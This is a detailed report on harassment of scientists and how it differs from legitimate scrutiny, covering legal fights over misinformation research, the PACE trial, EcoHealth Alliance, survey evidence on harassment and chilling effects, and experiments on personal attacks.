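| First main donor | Craig Newmark, founder of Craigslist | Knight Foundation |
| Work on the 2024 election | Some academic research; no rapid tracking | Rapid tracking of rumours |

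The figure for Washington comes from GeekWire. The most important difference seems to be the leaders' job security. Kate Starbird, who led the Washington centre's election work, was also a defendant in the Louisiana suit and a target of Jordan's investigation. But she and several of the centre's other founders were tenured professors, so the centre could lose a grant without losing its leaders. At Stanford, the people best known for the work held jobs that the university could let lapse.

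It is harder to compare how well the two universities backed their researchers. DiResta says Stanford spent millions on the legal fight, and it also filed a brief at the Supreme Court. She complains that it would not "correct the lies in the public domain", although it did publish a list of myths and facts about the partnership. Washington is a state university, and states are largely immune from damages suits in federal court. This may be why DiResta's list of defendants includes Stanford itself but only Starbird from Washington. But state records law also let critics obtain the Washington centre's emails.

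Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered. The centres also differed in size, in when their grants ended and in how willing their universities were to fight. Stanford's observatory might have closed when its money ran out even if its team had been tenured, and Washington's centre might have closed if Congress had pursued its students as hard as it pursued Stanford's. The comparison also does not prove that the pressure closed the observatory, though the timing and DiResta's account make it likely that the pressure contributed.

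### What the courts decided

The related case in which Doughty misquoted DiResta became *Murthy v. Missouri*. Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals, including Hoft and Hines, had sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Doughty found that they would probably win and barred much of the government from contacting platforms to seek such removals. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the Supreme Court threw it out by six votes to three on June 26, 2024.

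The majority decided the case on standing, which requires plaintiffs to show that the defendant caused them an injury the court can remedy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs had not linked the restrictions on their posts to particular officials. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had started doing so before many of their contacts with officials. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that Hines had shown enough to establish standing and that the White House had coerced Facebook. The majority did not decide whether any official had broken the law, so the ruling left the theory of government censorship unresolved.

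The Louisiana suit against the researchers produced better evidence. In December 2024 Doughty let the plaintiffs demand documents and testimony to establish that his court had jurisdiction. He dismissed the case on July 1, 2026, and DiResta quotes him agreeing that this discovery process had "confirmed the absence of any factual basis" for the claim that the projects had coerced platforms into censoring the plaintiffs. Hines's content appeared in one ticket, which an analyst had marked as out of scope. The Gateway Pundit appeared in 19, and the researchers had sent some of those to platforms, but nothing connected those tickets to Twitter's suspension of Hoft's account in February 2021. The ruling is persuasive because Doughty had once been so receptive to the plaintiffs' theory. But it came three years after the suit began and two years after the observatory lost its staff.

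X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) ended much sooner. The nonprofit, which urges advertisers to put pressure on platforms, had published reports that X was tolerating hate speech. X sued in July 2023, saying that the reports had driven advertisers away. It alleged that the CCDH had broken a contract by "scraping", or automatically copying, data from the platform. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the CCDH had accepted terms of service prohibiting scraping when it opened an account in 2019. X also alleged that the CCDH had broken an anti-hacking law by using someone else's login to reach X data held by another company, Brandwatch. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

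Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's suit against the CCDH in March 2024, partly under California's anti-SLAPP law. He wrote that X wanted "to have it both ways", avoiding the burdens of a defamation claim while demanding damages for harm to its reputation, according to Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In September 2024, EFF, a digital rights group, and others supported the CCDH in a brief arguing that journalists and researchers depend on scraping. No decision on the appeal appears to have been published.

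### Grant terminations and visa bans

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered an end to federal "censorship", which he said the previous administration had carried out under the pretext of fighting misinformation. That April the NSF began to cancel grants that did not fit its new priorities, including grants for research on misinformation. It said it would no longer support work against misinformation if that work could be used to infringe Americans' right to free speech. Jordan's committee had attacked the agency over this kind of funding 14 months earlier, but the NSF cited the president's order, not the committee's report. Unlike the subpoenas, the cancellations affected researchers who had never worked with the partnership or reported a post to anyone.

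The administration also used immigration law. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners responsible for censoring Americans, and in December his department extended them. An internal cable told consular officers to search applicants' work histories for fact-checking, content moderation or work against misinformation, and to seek to refuse visas to those who had done it. *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), an opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out what happened next. On December 5 the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking transparency rules. On December 23 Rubio barred five Europeans from the country:

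- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk about penalties under European law
- Imran Ahmed, the British head of the CCDH
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which had rated news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse.

Rubio accused them of organised efforts to "coerce American platforms". The accusation fits Breton best, since he could threaten a penalty as a public official. The others ran private groups that could publish, rate and campaign, but could not fine anyone.

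Ahmed had the most to lose because he was a US permanent resident with an American wife and child. He sued on Christmas Eve, alleging that the government was punishing him for his research and advocacy, and a judge temporarily blocked his detention the next day, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025).

In March 2026 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, challenged the whole policy. It said that some noncitizen members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or made plans to leave the United States, and that it had suspended its events there. The government's lawyer answered that people who merely advocated content moderation and had no ties to a foreign government had "nothing to fear". Judge James Boasberg was not convinced, because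 the government could not connect any of the private researchers and nonprofit leaders on Rubio's list to a foreign state's powers. On July 14 he suspended the policy, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by penalising one side of a public debate. He accepted that the government could act against foreign officials who force American platforms to suppress speech. The coalition later asked him to clarify the order, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a page by the coalition's lawyers, lists that request as undecided.

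Boasberg did not review the decisions against individuals, so Ahmed still depended on his own case. Judge Loretta Preska dismissed it on September 8, writing that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them, as Singh and Raymond (2026) reported in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*. She left the ban on detaining him in force for five business days so that he could appeal. His organisation, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said in *We will not be silenced* (2026) that it had asked her to extend the ban.

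## How can harassment be told apart from legitimate scrutiny?

Scientists who are harassed have sometimes done something wrong, and abusive people may join critics who are asking fair questions. The East Anglia researchers mishandled records requests while hostile bloggers pursued them, and Kevin Folta received threats after failing to disclose a donation. A university responding to such cases needs a way to separate fair demands from abuse, preferably without guessing the critics' motives.

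### Lewandowsky and Bishop's red flags

In January 2016 the psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Dorothy Bishop proposed a list of warning signs in the journal *Nature*. The idea came out of a Royal Society meeting the previous June, where scientists had described endless records requests and demands for data that were already public. Lewandowsky called the purpose "triage" in Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Transparency and Scrutiny vs. Harassment and Intimidation*. He and Bishop wanted to sort healthy debate from both bad research and harassment, so they looked for "red flags" on each side. Their ten areas included:

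- expertise, since a researcher or critic may be working outside their own field
- conflicts of interest
- openness about data and methods
- track record
- promoting work that has not been through peer review
- personal attacks, and criticism from anonymous sources or invented people.

Lewandowsky and Bishop did not treat any flag as proof. They wanted the same rules for everyone. For example, if researchers should publish a plan before they analyse their data, critics should publish one before they reanalyse it.

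They also named five "double-edged tools": calls for data, calls for retraction, records requests, social media posts and complaints. Each can expose fraud or waste a researcher's time. The Publication Plan's *Harassment* (2016) gives the example of a critic who publicly demands data that anyone can already download, which makes the researcher seem to be hiding something.

Lewandowsky admitted that motives were a difficult problem. In principle they should not matter, because other scientists can spot a bad reanalysis whoever wrote it. But a tobacco company can benefit without winning the argument, because the public may stop pressing for new laws if scientists merely appear to disagree. He also worried about medical data that could identify patients, and suggested that independent arbitrators should decide who gets it, since the original researchers might have their own motives.

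### The objections

A list like this can help researchers dismiss awkward critics. Pearce, Hartley and Nerlich (2016), in *Reviewing the evidence on transparency in science*, complained that Lewandowsky and Bishop had not explained how they chose the ten areas and had left out the public. They were especially doubtful about expertise as a test of critics, and gave the example of surgery to remove the ovaries. Some doctors said it had no significant side effects, but women who had had the operation disagreed in online comments and turned out to be right.

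Curry (2016), a climate scientist who often criticises her own field, thought that neither motives nor credentials should decide who sees data. She quoted a blogger who said that the University of Bristol, where Lewandowsky worked, had refused him data after he followed its approval process. The statistician Andrew Gelman was friendlier to the list but rejected one of its flags, arguing in *Will transparency damage science?* (2016) that researchers should be free to promote work before peer review if they publish the details. He accepted the flag for personal attacks and invented people, as long as it applied to researchers too. But he disagreed with a separate proposal in the article that set out the list, that everyone who reviews published work should give their name, because an anonymous critic can be right. Anyone can check a claim that a paper contains an arithmetical error, but not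 the attacks that "Mary Murphy" made on Ignacio Chapela's character.

People on any side can also call their critics illegitimate. Enstrom called scientists' objections to his tobacco-funded paper "unwarranted and illegitimate criticism." In *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*, critics of research on invasive species object that leading biologists have called them science deniers and compared them to people who question the cause of AIDS.

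Others thought the public's right to know should come first. Seife and Thacker (2015), in *Why it's OK for taxpayers to 'snoop' on scientists*, argued that citizens who pay a scientist's salary have a right, "within limits", to see what the scientist is doing. Thacker, a journalist and former Senate investigator, later gave an example in which disclosure helped scientists. Emails released by NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, showed its scientists complaining that it was misrepresenting hurricane research. The emails helped persuade Congress to investigate how the Bush administration had distorted science.

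The Union of Concerned Scientists disagreed with Seife and Thacker about where the limits on scrutiny should be. Huertas (2015), in *Transparency is Great, Harassment is Worth Preventing*, responded to a post they had written for the publisher PLOS and accused them of refusing to draw any line. PLOS then took their post down, which was a mistake because removing an argument for scrutiny made scientists look afraid of it. Halpern (2016), in *The Public Interest Lies in Promoting Transparency AND Protecting Scientists from Harassment*, wrote that the Union had not asked for the removal and had only been discussing corrections with an editor.

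The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Halpern also told the Columbia Journalism Review that universities should not get special treatment under records laws. He said Pennsylvania's broad exemptions had made it harder for journalists to investigate sexual abuse in Penn State's football programme.

Bishop has since seen politicians demand openness from some researchers and not others. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced a policy of "gold standard science", including transparent data and reproducible results. In *Gold standard science isn't gold standard if it's applied selectively* (2025), Bishop, who blogs as deevybee, describes searching a long Senate report on health spending for such requirements. She found them attached only to the $12.5 million for research on firearm injuries. Asking firearm researchers for open data is reasonable, but singling them out suggests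 that somebody dislikes the subject.

### The PACE trial

PACE was a British trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, also called myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME), a disabling illness whose cause is unknown. It compared specialist medical care alone with the same care plus one of three treatments: cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), graded exercise, or "pacing", in which patients adapt to the limits of their energy. In 2011 the researchers reported in *The Lancet* that about 60% of patients improved with CBT or graded exercise, compared with 45% with medical care alone. In 2013 they reported that 22% of patients had recovered with each of these two treatments, about three times the rate with medical care alone.

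Many patients did not believe the trial's findings. They said exercise made them worse, and they noticed that the researchers had relaxed their definition of recovery. The original plan required a physical function score of at least 85 out of 100, but the published analysis required only 60. Patients could enter the trial with a score as high as 65, so someone could get slightly worse and still meet that part of the definition.

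Queen Mary University of London, the main sponsor of the PACE trial, received 37 records requests about it in less than five years, containing more than 160 separate questions. Peter White, the lead investigator there, had to handle most of them. The university's evidence of a campaign, described in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2016), included a patients' forum moderator calling records requests "our best weapon" and another post that called the PACE researchers "fraudsters" and looked forward to "turning the screw on them". In 2013 a tribunal accepted that there was a campaign and that "hostile irrational criticism and threats" had driven people out of the field, as quoted in Information Rights and Wrongs' *Academic Freedom and FOI* (2013). The tribunal let the university withhold the minutes of trial committees and said the request for them should have been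 treated as "vexatious", the legal term for requests a public body may ignore.

The university then began refusing requests as vexatious. One person asked when the researchers had changed the recovery criteria, and in March 2015 the regulator agreed that the request was vexatious, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Queen Mary University of London* (2015). But the timing of that change was the central scientific question about the trial. A year later the regulator also supported the university against a retired maths teacher with the illness, who had asked for the 32 exact figures behind a small published graph. He had never sent the university a records request before. The university conceded that supplying the figures would not be onerous, but pointed to his critical videos and to what other people had written. He replied that he was not responsible for other people's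 behaviour, and that he would be first in line for any treatment that worked.

Alem Matthees, another patient, had more success. In March 2014 he asked for anonymised data on individual participants. This time Queen Mary University of London argued mainly that someone might identify the participants and that they had not agreed to publication. The regulator ordered the university to release the data, and in August 2016 a tribunal rejected the university's appeal by two votes to one. The data contained no direct identifiers such as sex or ethnicity, and the majority thought that identifying anyone was "an extremely remote possibility", according to Retraction Watch's *UK tribunal orders release of data from controversial chronic fatigue syndrome study* (2016). The university responded that it had wanted to share the data under confidentiality agreements. But the tribunal had noted the university's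 "seeming reluctance" to engage with academics who might challenge the findings, Applied Clinical Trials reported.

The tribunal also did not accept the university's account of its critics. An expert witness for the university had warned that "young men, borderline sociopathic or psychopathic" might try to identify patients. The panel found his view of the activists "grossly exaggerated" and wrote that the only actual evidence was that somebody had heckled Trudie Chalder, one of the lead investigators, at a seminar, according to MEAction's *Tribunal orders release of PACE data* (2016). MEAction is a patients' group that campaigned against the trial, but the quotations are from the judgment. The ruling shows that the university had little evidence connecting any harassment to this request, but it does not show that nobody was harassed. Other researchers in the field had told newspapers about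 death threats in 2011.

The data weakened the trial's main claims. In September 2016 the PACE team published its own analysis using the original definition of improvement. By that definition, about 20% of patients had improved with CBT or graded exercise, instead of 60%, though this was still twice the rate with medical care alone. Matthees, the psychologist Carolyn Wilshire and others then applied the original definition of recovery. They found that 7% had recovered with CBT, 4% with graded exercise and 3% with medical care alone, differences small enough to be due to chance.

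The trial's researchers replied that scientists have no agreed definition of recovery, that their revised definition gave results closer to those of earlier studies, and that the reanalysis did not justify a different conclusion. Their first point is fair, but it does not explain why a patient could enter the trial with a score of 65 and meet the recovery threshold with 60.

In October 2021 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, reversed its 2007 advice. It told doctors not to offer exercise programmes with fixed increases in activity, and to offer CBT only to help people manage the illness, not as a cure. NICE had reviewed many studies as well as patients' experiences, so the reversal was not a judgement on PACE alone. White and other specialists later argued that NICE had misread the evidence.

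Lewandowsky and Bishop's flags would have given a confusing answer in this case. Many of the critics were outside their field, some were anonymous and some made personal attacks. The researchers had credentials and peer-reviewed papers, but they were withholding the data. Counting the flags would not have shown that the critics were largely right about recovery. Not every request was reasonable after Matthees won, either. In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office ruled that a later PACE request was vexatious, and a tribunal dismissed the appeal.

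### EcoHealth Alliance

EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York, used NIH money to study bat coronaviruses that might infect people. It passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology between 2014 and 2019. On April 17, 2020, a reporter asked President Trump about a $3.7 million grant to the Wuhan laboratory. That figure was the total for the renewed EcoHealth project. Trump promised, "We will end that grant very quickly." A week later the NIH ended EcoHealth's grant, saying that the work no longer fitted its priorities. Seventy-seven Nobel laureates asked for a review.

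In July the NIH reinstated the grant but suspended it until EcoHealth met a list of conditions. Some were ordinary oversight, such as handing over its agreements with the Wuhan institute and its records of safety monitoring there. But the NIH also wanted things that no New York charity had the power to provide: a sample of the virus the institute had used to sequence the COVID-19 virus, an explanation for the apparent disappearance of a Chinese scientist, and an account of reduced mobile phone traffic around the laboratory in October 2019.

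In January 2023 the health department's inspector general concluded that the NIH had ended the grant improperly, and that neither the NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the Wuhan work effectively. EcoHealth had submitted a progress report almost two years late. It had also charged the government about $89,000 in costs that the rules did not allow, a small part of the roughly $8 million the auditors examined.

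The most serious dispute was about an experiment in which mice became sicker after infection with a modified bat virus. The NIH said EcoHealth should have reported this at once. EcoHealth said it had reported the data in 2018, and that its later report was late because the NIH's computer system had stopped it from filing. EcoHealth also never delivered the Wuhan laboratory notebooks the NIH had asked for. In May 2024, after Republicans and Democrats had criticised EcoHealth at a hearing, the health department suspended its funding. EcoHealth said it strongly disagreed and would contest the decision. In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years.

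The department based the ban on failures of reporting and oversight, so the ban is not evidence about where COVID-19 came from. Nobody has established that research funded by EcoHealth caused the pandemic. The NIH said the viruses studied under the grant were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have turned into it. This does not rule out an accident with some other virus, and China has not released records that could help settle the matter. People who suspect a laboratory accident also point to a 2018 proposal by EcoHealth and its partners, including the Wuhan institute, to give bat viruses a feature that the COVID-19 virus also has. The Pentagon's research agency refused to fund it. The proposal is a good reason to ask what the partners did next, but it doesn't show that they carried out the work.

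### Four questions to ask

PACE is a warning against judging critics by their credentials. Tone is a poor guide too. Mede and Volk (2026), in *Public backlash against science communicators*, interviewed 15 university communicators in nine countries, and found that most were more troubled by a fair argument made rudely than by a bad argument made politely. By that standard the tobacco industry's paid economist would have done better than many PACE patients. Four other questions are more useful:

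- **Is the claim accurate?** A critic can make an honest mistake, but should correct it when someone points it out.
- **Is the demand in proportion?** A critic should ask for what is needed to check the claim. Joe Barton had no need of Michael Mann's entire funding history to test a graph. The total burden counts as well, but treating separate critics as one campaign requires evidence that they are working together.
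- **Is the target the right one?** The person or body responsible for the work is a fair target. Families, junior staff and unrelated colleagues are not. It is also a bad sign if a critic demands openness only from researchers whose results are unwelcome.
- **Would an answer end the matter?** The critic should be able to say what evidence would be enough. Persistence proves little if the researcher has not given a proper answer.

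A threat of violence is harassment whatever the answers. Otherwise, no single question is decisive, and it is better to ask them about each action than about a whole campaign:

| Action | Accurate? | In proportion? | Right target? | Would an answer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthees's request for PACE data | Yes, the recovery criteria had changed | Yes, one anonymised data set | Yes, the university holding it | Largely; the data allowed a reanalysis |
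| Forum post about PACE "fraudsters" | No evidence of fraud | No, it wanted careers to end | No, it attacked people, not the analysis | No |
| Ending EcoHealth's grant in April 2020 | Link to the pandemic unproven | No, it stopped the whole project | Partly; EcoHealth ran the project | No, the NIH gave no faults to correct |
| The NIH's July 2020 conditions | Mixed | Some were, some were not | Only for EcoHealth's own records | Only if EcoHealth could do the impossible |
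| The inspector general's audit | Yes | Yes | Yes, both the NIH and EcoHealth | Yes, it made specific findings |

The July 2020 conditions show that a single letter can contain both scrutiny and demands that nobody could meet. The PACE critics included patients who wanted to check a calculation and people who wanted to ruin careers, and the two groups sometimes used the same forum. The same questions apply when a critic says that an AI evaluator lacks independence. Asking who paid for an evaluation is scrutiny, but publishing an evaluator's home address is not.

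## How common is harassment, and what does it do to research?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many scientists face harassment. The rates in the main surveys since 2020 range from 38% to 81%, mostly because the surveys asked different groups of scientists about different kinds of treatment. These rates also include isolated insults and threats, so they cover much more than harassment campaigns. Researchers have learned somewhat more about the effects, especially on what scientists choose to study and how often they speak in public.

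### The main surveys

Surveys of COVID-19 researchers by *Nature* and *Science* produced very different results. In 2021 *Nature* adapted a questionnaire from the Australian Science Media Centre and surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about the pandemic. *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic* (Van Noorden, 2021) reports that 15% had received death threats and 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence. *Science* surveyed people who had published research on COVID-19, whether or not they had ever given an interview, and released its results in March 2022. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that 38% of them had experienced at least one type of attack, whereas 81% in *Nature*'s survey had faced personal attacks at least occasionally. The relative gap was wider for death threats, which only 18 of *Science*'s respondents, about 3.5%, had received,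 according to *Almost 2 in 5 Covid-19 researchers have faced harassment, survey finds* (2022).

In *Global Hating* (2023), a survey of climate scientists by the campaign group Global Witness, 91% of those who had experienced online abuse said it had targeted their work, and 81% said it had targeted their credibility. Threats of physical violence were almost as common for men (16%) as for women (19%), but 13% of the women had also received threats of sexual violence. According to PBS's *39% of Climate Scientists Report Online Harassment*, about half of those abused reported anxiety, and about half said they had become less productive.

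*Stress and Quits Among Intimidated Scientists* (Peetz, Murray and colleagues, 2024) reports on a larger survey, run from Griffith University in Australia. The team wanted to compare scientists in two controversial areas, climate and food crops, with astronomers, whose work is rarely controversial. But more than half of the respondents placed themselves in other fields, and only 118 were climate scientists. Because people disagree about what counts as "intimidation", the survey asked about specific incidents. It counted single incidents as well as repeated ones, and included bullying and sexual harassment by colleagues. Two in five respondents had experienced intimidation in the previous five years. The team describes personal harassment as coming mostly from inside institutions, so this figure is a poor measure of how many scientists outsiders have targeted.

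| Survey | Who answered | How the organisers found them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peetz and colleagues, August to December 2020 | 2,086 scientists in many fields | Emailed about 70,000 authors of papers; 2.9% gave usable answers | 41% intimidated in the past five years |
| *Nature*, 2021 | 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19 | Email invitations from the journal and five science media centres | 81% had personal attacks at least occasionally |
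| *Science*, published 2022 | 510 authors of COVID-19 research | Asked 9,585 authors; 5% answered | 38% had at least one type of attack |
| Global Witness, published 2023 | 468 climate scientists | Email invitations to a survey on the pollster YouGov's platform | 39% had online harassment or abuse |

Survey results also depend on the period covered. *Science* asked COVID-19 researchers about harassment over roughly two years. Its publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, asked its members about their whole careers, and 51% of those who answered reported some kind of harassment.

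### Why these surveys cannot show prevalence

A scientist who has received a death threat has a strong reason to answer a survey about threats, while one who has had no trouble may ignore it. *Science* approached 9,585 researchers, and about 194 reported an attack. The true share among those approached could be anywhere from 2%, if no nonrespondents had been attacked, to 97%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range would require information about the nonrespondents.

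A bigger sample does not solve this problem. Peetz and colleagues' survey had four times as many respondents as the one by *Science*, but a lower response rate. To estimate prevalence, researchers would need to pick scientists at random from a defined group and persuade most of them to answer.

Where researchers recruit can also distort estimates of how common harassment is. *Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment* used Twitter to recruit American doctors and scientists for a survey about online harassment in the summer of 2022. Becker's Physician Leadership reports that 66% of the 359 respondents had experienced harassment on social media and 18% said they had been doxxed. This method misses scientists who never used Twitter and those who had left it because of abuse.

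The surveys still give a minimum count. In *Nature*'s survey, 15% of respondents, or about 48 people, reported death threats. That count would stand even if nobody who didn't respond had been threatened, and it shows that death threats extend beyond a handful of famous cases.

### Media exposure and abuse

Scientists who appear in the media report more abuse. In the Global Witness climate survey, 73% of those who appeared at least once a month had experienced online abuse, compared with 12% of those who never did. The groups had only about 60 and 90 people, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. *Science* also found that harassment rose with the attention researchers received on social media, in the news and as policy advisers.

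Interviews may not be what causes the abuse, because scientists who appear in the media every month may also be more senior, hold stronger opinions or work on more controversial questions. Abuse also rose with publications, from 24% of climate scientists with fewer than six papers to 49% of those with more than ten, and a long career gives people more time to make enemies. The subject matters too, even among scientists who speak to the media. Catalan News' *Over half of climate scientists speaking in media face harassment or insults* (2024) reports a Spanish survey in which 53% of those who discussed climate change had faced harassment or insults, against 74% of those who discussed COVID-19. In *Science*'s survey, people who had publicly opposed treating COVID-19 with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, until there was enough evidence that it worked were especially likely to report harassment.

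The link between media appearances and harassment could also be stronger than it looks, because a scientist who stopped giving interviews after a wave of threats would now count as someone who rarely appears in the media.

The timing of abuse is better evidence that publicity causes it. Helene Muri, a Norwegian climate scientist who speaks to journalists about once a week, noticed a spike in hostile messages after each appearance, according to VICE News' *Sexist Internet Trolls Are Targeting Women Climate Scientists Now*. That is one person's experience, but it fits the survey results. Publicity probably brings abuse, though nobody has measured how much a single interview adds to the risk. Avoiding the media does not remove the risk, since one in eight of the climate scientists who had never appeared in the media had still experienced abuse.

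### Departures of American health officials

Resignations are easier to count than insults, but it is hard to tell why people resign. *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (Ward, Stone and colleagues, 2022) combined a survey with a search of news reports and other public records, covering March 2020 to January 2021.

The survey went to all 2,430 local health departments in their national association, and 583 (24%) answered. It asked whether anyone had harassed the department or its officials over the pandemic since March 2020, and listed types of harassment from general backlash on social media to vandalism. Of the departments that answered, 57% reported harassment, 43% said somebody had targeted their leaders, and 15% said somebody had threatened an employee's safety or family.

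The team used the public records to identify 222 state and local officials who had left their posts. There were also reports of harassment for 80 of them (36%), but Ward and colleagues warn against concluding that harassment drove those officials out. They found 30 officials who had received direct threats, and only 10 of those left. In the survey, 25 departments said that a total of 32 leaders had resigned or lost their positions because of political pressure or conflict.

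The comparison between those who left and those who stayed is also weak. Reports of harassment were no more common among the officials who left (36%) than among leaders in the survey (43%), though journalists may never learn of abuse that an official would mention in a survey. The records also included 34 officials who nearly left but stayed, and 32 of them had faced harassment. This isn't evidence that harassment makes people stay, because journalists rarely write about an official who keeps a job unless something else has happened. Some of the 222 would also have left in a normal year, since 58 retired.

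Officials said they were disillusioned because they were exhausted and short of staff, politicians ignored their advice, and neighbours who had once trusted them blamed them for rules, including some they had not made. Harassment probably contributed to many departures, but the study does not show how many officials would have stayed without it.

Later research has not settled the question. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, an analysis of newspaper articles from 2020 to 2023, counted 28 officials who resigned rather than face more harassment. Newspapers are useful for finding such cases but don't reliably show how common they are. *US Adults’ Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* cites surveys in which 23% of public health workers said they had felt bullied, threatened or harassed because of their jobs, compared with about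 40% of those in leadership positions.

### The 2003 grant list

The best evidence of a chilling effect on research topics comes from a failed political attack on NIH grants. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed revoking five grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected the proposal by two votes. In October other Republicans asked the NIH to explain the medical benefit of ten grants, but a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Most of these researchers studied sexual behaviour, drug use and other subjects related to HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobby group, later said it had written the list.

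Republicans apologised and asked the NIH to ignore the list. The agency reviewed every grant anyway and defended them all, and none of the researchers lost their funding. The scientists therefore feared a budget cut but never had to adapt to one.

Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the scientists and then surveyed all 162 whose grants the politicians or the list had named. In 2006, 82 of them (51%) completed the survey. They reported several kinds of change:

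- 51% removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later applications.
- 17% dropped a study or chose not to renew one because they or their administrators thought it politically hopeless.
- 7% redesigned their research to make it less sensitive. One switched from single people with minority sexual preferences to married heterosexual couples.
- Four people changed jobs. Two moved to research posts with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research.

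Most of the scientists who changed their wording carried on with the same work. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one explained. The scientists said NIH staff often recommended such changes. The new wording made it harder to tell from the NIH's public database what research taxpayers were funding, even though the attack had been made in the name of accountability.

About 10% of the scientists felt proud to see their names on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Several called being listed a "badge of honor" and became more determined to finish their research, but even they censored themselves in some way. Kempner found no clear difference in rank, sex or discipline between people who retreated and people who felt emboldened, though 82 people may be too few to reveal one.

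Kempner acknowledges that the study cannot prove that the controversy caused these changes. The scientists were recalling decisions from two or three years earlier, and there was no comparison group of similar researchers who were not on the list. The people who answered may not have been typical. Three scientists refused to take part because they feared somebody might subpoena the data, and eight were especially eager to take part. The survey also missed younger researchers who saw what had happened and never applied for a grant in the field.

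More recent figures on avoided topics concern laws rather than harassment. In a survey that Ithaka S+R (2026) published in April, 20% of researchers said they had avoided certain topics because of state laws and policies. The share was 29% in states with laws on "divisive concepts", which restrict how institutions deal with subjects such as race and sex. The difference suggests that the laws had an effect, but researchers in those states may also have more readily blamed the law for choices they would have made anyway.

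### Speaking less, or more

Abuse leads some scientists to say less about their work and others to say more. In Global Witness's survey, 41% of those who had experienced abuse said it had made them less likely to post about climate on social media, while 23% said more likely. The two groups were closer in size in the Griffith University survey. Peetz, Hales and colleagues (2025) report in *The Advancement of Knowledge amidst Exit, Voice and Silence Responses* that 23% spoke less about their research after their most serious incident and 20% spoke more.

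Harassment can do harm even if the total number of interviews stays the same. Peetz and colleagues found that the outcome depended largely on whether the incident had damaged the scientist's self-confidence and whether senior managers had been supportive. If confident people with supportive managers give more of the interviews, the public hears from a narrower range of scientists.

*Nature*'s respondents seemed more discouraged. About 60% said trolling and personal attacks had affected their willingness to speak to the media in future, compared with 40% in the earlier Australian survey, according to Cosmos. But most also described their experiences with the media as positive, and people who say they are less willing may still agree to interviews.

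*Coping with an antagonistic climate*, based on interviews with researchers in Sweden, describes scientists who delayed publishing because they expected a backlash. A count of publications would not reveal these delays, because the papers eventually appear like any others. One interviewee was more cheerful, and argued that scientists should be happy when people deny their findings, because it means the work is relevant.

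### Which attacks lower belief in a finding?

Harassment campaigns also aim to change what the public believes. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on whether personal attacks do this, the first with 439 American college students and the second with 199 adults from across the country. Participants read short scientific claims, each from a named researcher, and rated them on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". The claims were invented or obscure, so that nobody would start with a firm opinion.

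Half of the 12 claims that mattered appeared alone. Each of the others came with a sentence attacking the data, the scientist or both. In one claim, a Dr. Martinez had found that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Some participants also read that the study had no control group, and others that Martinez had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for more than eight years. The table shows how far each attack moved the average rating against the claim.

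| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

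Attacks over a financial interest or past misconduct lowered belief about as much as criticism of the study's data, though Barnes and colleagues had expected purely personal attacks to do less damage. The differences among the four most damaging attacks were small enough to be chance, and the two attacks on competence had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that people care more about a scientist's honesty than about their competence.

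This makes money a convenient subject for someone who wants to discredit a finding. Finding a flaw in a study takes expertise, but anyone can look up who paid for it. The participants may still have been reasonable, since a person who knows nothing about foot powder has good reason to be more careful with a claim from the manufacturer's consultant.

The experiments are an imperfect guide to real campaigns for two reasons. Participants read that official investigators had found fabrication, so the results don't show how much an opponent's unproven accusation would hurt. The sentence about sloppiness only reported what colleagues felt, which may partly explain why it had so little effect. Participants also gave their ratings immediately, without hearing the scientist's reply.

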